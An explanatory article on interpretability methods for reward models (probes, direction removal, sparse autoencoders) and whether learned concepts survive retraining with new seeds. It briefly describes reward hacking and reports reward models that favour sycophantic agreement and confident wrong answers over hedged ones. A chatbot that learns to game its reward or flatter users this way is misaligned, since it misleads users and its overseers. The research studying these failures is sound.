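# Interpretable concepts in reward models and their stability across training seeds

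## What a reward model is and what a training seed changes

A reward model is a language model retrained to output a number instead of words. It takes a prompt and a response and predicts how much people would like that response. Developers use it to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. This reinforces any trait that raises the score, so if answers score higher merely for being long, the chatbot's answers grow longer.

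Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, therefore want to know which concepts a reward model has learned. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as length, hedging or agreement with the user. Training uses random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed, so a different seed produces a different network. A concept found in one reward model may come from the preference data and return each time the model is retrained, or it may appear only because of the seed used in that run.

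### From human preferences to a score

A chatbot begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, in this case examples of good answers. Next, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. Having people judge every answer the chatbot produces during training would be far too slow, so developers train a reward model on these pairs to judge the answers instead.

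*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to use a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot to maximize its expected score minus a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those it gave before this training. In best-of-n reranking, the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no retraining. Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking.

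How common this practice still is in 2026 depends on the task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes trained reward models from rules that check a final answer and from language models acting as judges. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests, the program takes less compute and gives the same verdict every time. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for the Mellum 2 language model used only such checks, and every prompt in the corpus allowed one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reserves learned rewards for tasks that programs cannot check, especially open-ended helpfulness.

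The single-number model has competition even there. DeepSeek dropped it entirely for its V4 series. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the replacement, a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons its way to a verdict using written rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mix of rules, generative judges and outcome reward models (a name that usually means learned scorers of whether an answer is correct). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a generative judge for uncheckable tasks, trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that models trained heavily on checkable rewards "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". The scalar reward model is therefore still in use, but it is not the default everywhere. Nobody outside the companies can say how common it is, because the makers of the best-known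 closed chatbots do not publish their full training recipes.

The shift to judges that write out their verdicts limits how widely findings about scalar models apply. These judges still have their word-predicting layer, and much of the analysis of reward models depends on that layer being gone.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and its free constant

Most scalar reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B, both to the same prompt. Then

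P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose, which is about 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

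Only the gap enters the formula. Let x be the prompt, and let C(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where y is the response. Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant cancels for every pair, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. With C(x) = 10, the two responses above score 12.0 and 10.5, and the prediction is still 0.82. A score of 12.0 from one model and 2.0 from another therefore doesn't show which model rates the answer more highly. For the same reason, the loss does not make one model's scores comparable across prompts.

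The constant C(x) does not affect best-of-n reranking, which compares answers to one prompt. It also does not affect the ideal solution of RLHF, because it adds the same amount whatever the chatbot replies. It becomes a problem when several reward models are compared. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered this when they combined models into ensembles, because the median or minimum of the scores has no meaning if each model has its own C(x). To fix the constant, they added a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of r(x, A) + r(x, B), which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Few public reward models come with any guarantee of this kind, so a researcher who compares them has to use differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

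Score gaps are hard to compare across models that differ in design because their scales can be very different. This happens even though scale affects a model's predictions. Doubling every score turns the gap of 1.5 into 3.0 and raises the predicted probability to 0.95, whereas adding a constant changes neither. The paper on *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, compared two public models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with about eight billion parameters. Depending on the type of prompt, the average size of the gap between preferred and rejected responses ran from 4.5 to 9.4 units in Skywork and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. A concept that shifts the score by 0.05 therefore has a negligible effect in Skywork and a large one in ArmoRM. Dividing each effect by the model's own typical gap, or comparing only signs and rankings, avoids this problem.

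### One direction in place of a vocabulary

A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Skywork has 32 layers, and after each one it holds 4,096 numbers for every position in the text. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space, and projecting a point onto it measures how far along the arrow the point lies. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information from an early layer can remain available to later ones.

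In a chatbot the last layer compares the final point with one direction for each entry in the vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, and turns the results into probabilities for the next word. To build a reward model, engineers remove that layer and put a single direction in its place:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here h is the final hidden state, the list of activations at the last position once the model has read the whole prompt and response. The reward direction is w, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Nadaf builds the whole library on the observation that w gives a reward model a natural axis, fixed by its construction, for measuring what any part of the network contributes. ArmoRM has 19 such directions, one per objective, and a further component weights them differently for each prompt, so an analyst who wants one direction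 has to settle for an average.

The new part has only about four thousand numbers in Skywork, a network of eight billion. Preference training usually adjusts the rest of the network as well, but it starts from what the base model already has and uses little data. One of the datasets that Eisenstein and colleagues used has 44,000 dialogue examples, and only half of them went into training reward models. That much data can change how the network weighs tone or accuracy, but it seems unlikely to teach the network from scratch what tone and accuracy are. This suggests that most of what a reward model can represent predates preference training. Consistent with this, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma lean towards different values, as their base models do.

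Researchers call the internal counterpart of a concept a feature, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept, predicts the concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. In practice that structure is very often a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it. This definition is hard to meet in work on reward models, where the causal part usually hasn't been shown yet. It is more convenient to use the term loosely, for any unit of internal activity that some method has picked out, whether or not it matches a concept or affects the score.

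Barez and colleagues caution that, under either usage, finding one direction that works for a concept does not prove that the model represents the concept only in that direction.

### Three seeds, and two changes that are not seeds

Randomness enters a study of reward models at three stages, and papers do not always make clear which stage "different seeds" refers to. A change of base model or preference data is easy to mistake for a change of seed.

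| Change | What differs between two runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Initial weights of the base model; sample and order of its training text | Architecture, source of the text, preference pairs |
| Fine-tuning seed | Initial values of the reward direction; order of the preference pairs | Base model, preference pairs |
| Dictionary seed | Random choices in training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features | The reward model itself |
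| Base model | Architecture, training text and seed, all at once | At best, the preference pairs |
| Preference data | The judgements that the model learns from | At best, the base model and the seeds |

Unlike the other two seeds, the dictionary seed affects only the tool, not the reward model. If two runs of the tool on the same reward model give different features, the model cannot be the cause. When we compare a Llama-based reward model with a Gemma-based one, we cannot attribute the difference to chance because too much else has changed.

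Eisenstein and colleagues separated the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed most cleanly. They trained five T5 base models from scratch on the same corpus at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within a size, the five differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each base model on each task with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 models form 300 pairs. In 50 of the pairs, the two models share a base model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, while in the other 250 the pretraining seed differs too. Comparing the two groups shows how much the pretraining seed adds to the differences between reward models.

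Accuracy varies little with the seed. On the summarisation task, the 25 largest models picked the human-preferred response 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Two models can be this close in accuracy on held-out pairs and still compute their scores differently. Eisenstein and colleagues compared scores, rankings and the resulting chatbots, but did not look at internal features. Training many reward models from different seeds and comparing their concepts one by one would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a study. This is partly because pretraining takes most of the compute.

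### Presence and use

A concept is present in a reward model if someone can read it from the activations. It is in use if it changes the score, and this effect can be positive or negative, large or small. Either property can persist when the model is retrained with a different seed, even if the other does not.

A toy model with a two-number hidden state shows the difference. The first number measures how heavily formatted a response is, and the second measures how accurate it is. A response with the state (1, 1) scores 1.5 if the reward direction is (−0.5, 2), 2.5 if it is (0.5, 2), and 2 if it is (0, 2). All three models represent formatting equally, but it lowers the score in the first, raises it in the second and has no effect in the third.

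Two real models come close to the first two cases. Nadaf gave Skywork and ArmoRM pairs of texts that differed in a single respect and divided the change in score by the spread of the scores. More confident wording lowered Skywork's score by 2.08 and raised ArmoRM's by 2.40. For heavier formatting, the changes were −0.95 and +0.91. Both models must register the two properties in some form, since their scores changed with them, but the changes had opposite signs. Each figure comes from only two pairs of texts, so the example illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about the models themselves. In another test in the same paper, adding a "confidence" direction to the activations raised the score in both models, which conflicts with the drop in Skywork's score for confident wording.

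A concept's effect on reward can differ in size between models without changing sign. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a strong bias towards long responses in OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-based reward model, and attributes the difference from the other models it tested to their training, which aimed to remove that bias. Neither this comparison nor Nadaf's varied the seed, and the models differ in design and training recipe. The comparisons therefore show that models can use a concept differently, but not how much of that variation chance alone would produce.

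A concept is seed-stable if it reappears when only the seed changes and its effect on the reward keeps the same sign and a similar size. Reading the concept from the activations of every retrained model shows only that it is present. If half of those models reward confident wording and the other half penalize it, the concept is stable in presence but unstable in use, and chatbots trained on models from different halves would learn opposite habits.

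## Testing for a concept that can be named

The gap between two scores rarely shows which concept produced it. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, give the example of two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, scored one answer 1.23 and the other −0.92. The higher-scoring answer was more accurate but also shorter, so accuracy, brevity or both could account for the gap.

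Researchers who already suspect that a model represents a concept can test for it with a probe, which is a simple classifier or a single direction fitted to the model's activations to detect that concept. They write texts that vary the concept and little else, record the model's activations on those texts, and fit the probe. They then test the probe on text of another kind and compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

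### From contrast pairs to a probe

A contrast pair is two texts that ideally differ only in the concept being tested. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues use such pairs in *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026). To study hedging, they compare "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" with "The answer is 12" as responses to the same question. The hedged response is also seven words longer, so ruling out length would require further pairs in which a neutral seven-word opening replaces the hedge.

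The reward model then reads both texts, and the researcher records the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. Fein and colleagues used the last layer at the last token, which is where the model computes the score. Earlier layers hold different information. Nadaf found that in a Skywork model, the score gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. A probe that succeeds halfway through the layers of such a model detects information that has had little effect on the score by that point.

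There are two common ways to fit the probe. Logistic regression searches for a direction v and a constant c that make sigmoid(v · h + c) close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for texts without it. The difference-of-means method averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts:

p = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|.

Here m₊ is the average for texts with the concept, and m₋ is the average for texts without it. Dividing by the length of their difference gives p a length of 1.

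A logistic probe can use any combination of activations that separates the groups, including accidental cues. Fein and colleagues built most of their probes from about 500 examples, and the hidden state of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a logistic probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so high accuracy on its training texts is not evidence that it has found the concept. The difference of means can't be adjusted to fit the labels in this way, because the two group averages determine it completely. But it includes every average difference between the groups, wanted or not, so if the hedged texts are longer, the "hedging" direction will partly reflect length.

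Logistic probes are therefore better for testing whether a concept can be read from the activations, while differences of means are better for finding a direction to remove or add. Fein and colleagues chose the difference of means for removal, citing the AxBench benchmark, where it was the best method for detecting concepts.

A probe also has to work on text unlike its training examples. New questions in the same template are a weak test because a probe that only recognises the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" would pass. Fein and colleagues tested their hedging direction outside the template by removing it from the activations while the models scored RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. They collected the 257 cases where the top-scoring response changed, and GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without being told which was which. The average was 2.40 for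 the original top-scoring responses and 3.29 for the ones that replaced them. The direction therefore captures some hedging outside the template, though the shift is modest.

Length was harder to transfer between datasets. The choice of dataset affected the result, so the team fitted a new length probe for open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics questions.

### Comparing a probe with random labels

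High accuracy may reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to name the part of speech of each word. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference:

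selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

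This design needs adjusting for reward models. A probe can reuse the tags it memorised for words, because words recur in new text, but whole responses almost never recur. If every response gets its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on new responses, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this in small models trained on artificial sequences, where control probes for a two-way task averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% with labels shuffled across whole sequences, while the real probes scored close to 100%. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorise.

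A stricter control attaches the random labels to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which states were labelled successful.

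The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. A reward-model study could use the prompt in place of the position, shuffling labels among responses to the same prompt to test whether the probe relies on the response or only on the topic.

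Difference-of-means directions need a further control because excess capacity isn't their main risk. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares these directions with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels, and scales each comparison by the spread of that control's results. A study of reward models could remove a few hundred random directions, one at a time, and check how often the score changes as much as it does when the concept's direction is removed.

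Researchers have criticised selectivity too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is easier and less like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent. According to Barez and colleagues, when selectivity is low we can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious features.

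### Length and hedging in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* applies contrast pairs to five public reward models. Three come from Skywork's second-generation pipeline and are built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is the Allen Institute's model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth is OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa-based model.

To test for length, the team used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length has no effect, this rate should be the same for the concise and verbose versions of the correct solution.

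The team tested hedging on MMLU, PlausibleQA, BigBench and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. They argue that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The table shows how much accuracy falls when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one is not. "After removal" refers to the same test after the team removed the matching probe direction from the activations.

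| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins (%) | Verbose correct solution wins (%) | Verbose, after removal (%) | Loss from hedging (points) | Loss from hedging, after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
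| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

DeBERTa and the four newer models have opposite length biases. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models did worse on the verbose solutions, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that training these models against length bias overcorrected.

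However, the pairs differ in more than length, because the rewriting prompt also asked for extra explanation and context. The models may therefore penalise padding more than length. On RewardBench 2, all four newer models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is compatible with the mathematics result, because good answers in a general benchmark may be longer, whereas the mathematics test holds correctness fixed.

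Hedging lowered accuracy in all five models, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to state guesses as facts. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, for instance, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases.

### Removing a direction

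To remove a concept, a researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe direction p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Suppose that a reward model has a two-number hidden state, where the first number measures verbosity and the second measures accuracy. The reward direction is w = (0.5, 0.25), and the constant b is zero. A verbose response has the state (3, 4) and a concise one has (1, 4). Their scores are

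- verbose: 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5
- concise: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so p = (1, 0). Removing p turns both states into (0, 4), and both responses now score 1.0.

Changing the reward direction instead gives the same scores. Substituting h′ into the score gives

w · h′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h) = [w − (w · p) p] · h.

The expression in square brackets is a new reward direction. In the example it is (0.5, 0.25) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.25), which scores both original states at 1.0. Removing a concept at the last layer therefore changes only the final scoring step. Methods that intervene earlier, such as activation patching and steering, aren't equivalent to changing the reward direction, because later layers process the altered activations.

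The same algebra limits what a difference-of-means probe at the last layer can show. The score is a weighted sum, so the reward direction applied to the difference of means is

w · (m₊ − m₋) = average score with the concept − average score without it.

The overlap between the probe p and the reward direction equals the gap in average score between the two groups of responses, divided by the distance between their average activations. Anyone could calculate the gap from the scores alone, without looking inside the model. Removing p also brings the gap to zero on the texts used to define p, even if those texts were grouped at random. Such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate internal concept. Better evidence comes from testing the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it, and from showing that removing p leaves other judgements intact.

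Removing a bias may also damage the model's other judgements if the paired responses differ in more than that bias. Suppose the verbose response is also slightly more accurate, with the state (3, 5). The difference of means becomes (2, 1), which points exactly along the reward direction (0.5, 0.25). Removing it sets every score to zero, so the model can no longer tell good responses from bad ones. A real model comes closer to this case the more the bias overlaps with other qualities that earn reward.

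### Biases that removal reduced and biases that it did not

Removal almost eliminated the loss from hedging, as the table shows. Much of that follows from the algebra, since the test questions came from the same datasets as the probes and used the same template. The behaviour that remained is more informative. On MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer first and 98.6% of the time when it had not. After removal, these rates fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The direct wording now usually scored higher only when the model could identify the right answer, which the algebra does not guarantee.

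Removing either direction barely changed general accuracy. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing the length direction. In another test, each model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, and removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. The paper compares removal with the unmodified models and with a rival correction method, but a comparison with removing random directions would have strengthened the case for these particular directions.

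A concept can remain readable after one direction is removed. This is the main point of *Refit the Probe*, whose subtitle says that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Fein and colleagues fitted new classifiers after removing one logistic direction. The AUROC for hedging started between 0.81 and 1.00 and fell to 0.56 or less in every model. For length, it fell from 1.00 to 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model, so a good deal of that model's information about length lay along other directions.

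Sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, was hard to remove. The team added a suggested answer to the prompt and measured how often the reward model favoured it. On questions that the models could otherwise rank correctly, they favoured a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The probe separated agreement from disagreement, but removing what it detected reduced helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement. In the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B, tested on BigBench, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Agreement with right suggestions, on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the Allen Institute's model, tested on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

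Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, but the evidence for that is weaker. They measured whether rewards rise for text that is more probable under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the test used no contrast pairs, so such text may simply be better. The paper also reports no test of how rewards change when a style direction is removed. In the refitting test, the AUROC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one removal, and the top of that range is lower than it was for length. These results don't establish that style is too tangled for a linear fix, though it may well be.

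### One pipeline on three base models

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the base model matters. All three penalised verbose solutions and hedging, but by different amounts. The verbosity penalty was 7.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 13.9 on Qwen3 8B and 11.8 on Qwen3 0.6B. Agreement with wrong suggestions was 31%, 24% and 43%, in the same order.

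Removing the confidence directions also affected the models differently. In one test, the team added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label correlated with the model's ability to pick the right answer. Removing the directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model. A half-strength removal left the Llama model at 0.35. Confidence wording was apparently mostly a bias in the Qwen3 model but partly useful information in the Llama model.

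The training recipe can matter as much as the base model. The Allen Institute's model and Skywork's larger Llama-based model both start from the Llama 3.1 8B family, yet verbosity lowered the Allen Institute model's score by 25.0 points and the Skywork model's by 7.5. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the random seed, because each model is a single training run and the models differ in more than their seeds.

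### Six concepts in a benchmark

*Probing Preference Representations* measures how well a probe can read six concepts from many reward models. Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with labels from two existing datasets of rated responses. For each concept, they kept the reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state. They used between 9,829 and 14,735 examples per concept for training and about 1,000 for testing. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per concept, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a middle one.

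The best model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. The paper's text gives 64.5% for the hard version, but its table lists that figure for a different model. No model ranked high on all six concepts. Harmlessness varied most on the easy version, from 54.5% to 90.9%.

We can probably learn little about the models from some of these accuracies. On easy complexity, five reward models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma all scored exactly 90.9%, and on easy verbosity three scored exactly 82.2%. Most likely, their classifiers gave every response the most common label, so the accuracy just equals that label's frequency. Selectivity or AUROC would reveal this, but the main tables include neither. The benchmark's baselines had also been through preference training, so its scores can't show whether a concept came from that training or existed before it.

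Huo and colleagues also checked whether MRMBench predicts a reward model's usefulness. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama base models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and used each to train a chatbot. For every concept, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate. But more data and a larger base model could improve probe accuracy and win rate independently, so the correlation doesn't show that the concepts themselves made the chatbots better.

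Their other method, inference-time probing, tries to identify the concepts behind a particular score. It finds the average hidden state, or centroid, for each label of each concept, and then measures how far a new response lies from it:

d = |h(x, y) − c|, where c is the centroid.

The paper interprets a small distance as reliance on that concept. For example, a request for instructions to make a pipe bomb fell close to the harmlessness centroids. But this formula doesn't include the reward direction, so the distance measures the concept's presence, and interpreting it as reliance assumes that the reward model uses the concept.

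A large distance from every centroid can still be a helpful warning sign. During chatbot training, the team skipped responses that lay more than 140 units from every centroid. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with no skipping and 54.3% when the team skipped the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single seed. The reward model may be less reliable on distant responses, perhaps because they are unlike anything in the benchmark.

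### Reward models with labelled components

Some developers build the labels into the reward model. ArmoRM's 19 outputs have names such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "code style". To build it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024) froze a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and used linear regression to predict human or machine ratings from its final hidden state. Each output is therefore a linear probe that predicts a rating instead of a yes-or-no label. The weights on the outputs depend on the prompt, so safety can count for more when the prompt is dangerous. The combined model scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench, up from 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model on the same base.

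This is clearer than a single unexplained number, because a reader can see which outputs raised a score. But regression finds whatever in the hidden state best predicts the ratings, so an output may not measure the concept it is named after. In the two-number example, the responses differ only in verbosity. If raters called the more verbose one more helpful, a component fitted to their ratings would give its weight to verbosity and still be labeled "helpfulness".

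Something like this happened in ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues found that most of the outputs correlated strongly with the verbosity output. They corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of it,

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity,

and chose λᵢ so that the correlation came to zero on a reference dataset. That guarantees nothing about other text, or about responses to one prompt. Fein and colleagues found such a failure in a different length correction. It cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts, but among responses to the same prompt the correlation still averaged 0.116.

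The labels also depend on who did the rating. ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness. One predicts the ratings of 200 annotators in the United States, and the other predicts GPT-4's ratings under a different rubric. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the judges and rubrics differ. An accurate name for either would be "the helpfulness rating that these judges would probably give".

Researchers can overlook these limits when they use the outputs as independent goals. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained chatbots on mixtures of ArmoRM's outputs and tested them on five outputs, three of which were not used in training. It used the first-stage outputs, which come before the verbosity correction. A chatbot that only learned to write longer answers could therefore improve on objectives it had never trained on. Using each output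 to score contrast pairs that differ only in length would show how much of the improvement length could explain.

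## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has thought to test. One public reward model raised an answer's score for ending in "Thank you. No problem!" and lowered it for containing a web address, which few people would have guessed. To find such effects without guessing them first, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They pick out the features that accompany high or low scores, then work out which concept, if any, each feature matches.

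### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model under study, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE on them without changing the model.

For an activation h, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W(h − c)).

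W is a matrix with one row per feature, c is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry per feature, and a feature is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder then computes

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. The M directions form the dictionary, which is usually much larger than the activation. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used 16,384 features, eight times the length of the activations in their smaller reward model.

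Training reduces the reconstruction error, |h − ĥ|², averaged over many activations. That alone would not produce readable features, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in endless ways. A sparsity rule favours the ways that use few features. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, used a penalty of this kind. The penalty also tends to make the SAE underestimate the strength of active features. Gated SAEs reduce this problem by computing whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

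The TopK rule needs no penalty because it keeps only the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the list (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4). Shi and colleagues set K to 64, so at most 0.4% of their features are active at once.

Researchers want sparsity because any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts that a model can represent. If the SAE has to describe each activation with a few features, those features may correspond to concepts. The loss does not guarantee this, and it does not include the reward. After training, a researcher labels each feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common, or by asking another language model to describe it. Training the SAE with a different seed can produce partly different features from the same model, which complicates any comparison between retrained models.

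### From features to a score

At the last layer, the SAE splits the score into one contribution per feature. The score is r = w · h + b, where w is the reward direction. Let e = h − ĥ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Substituting ĥ + e for h gives

r = f₁(w · d₁) + … + f_M(w · d_M) + (w · c + b) + w · e.

Each feature therefore has a fixed weight, w · dᵢ, and adds its strength times that weight to the score. The term w · c + b is the same for every text, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Leaving out w · e gives the usual approximation, in which the score is a weighted sum of feature strengths plus a constant.

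Suppose that an "apology" feature has the weight −0.8 and a "list" feature has the weight 0.4. Response A activates "apology" at 2.0 and "list" at 1.5, while response B activates only "list", at 1.0. Ignoring the constant, their scores are

- A: 2.0 × (−0.8) + 1.5 × 0.4 = −1.0
- B: 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The apology contributes −1.6 to the gap between A and B, and the longer list contributes +0.2, so the features predict that A will score 1.4 below B. If the reward model actually scores A 2.0 below B, the features explain 70% of the gap. The other −0.6 comes from the reconstruction errors, so the apology is the main reason that A scores lower.

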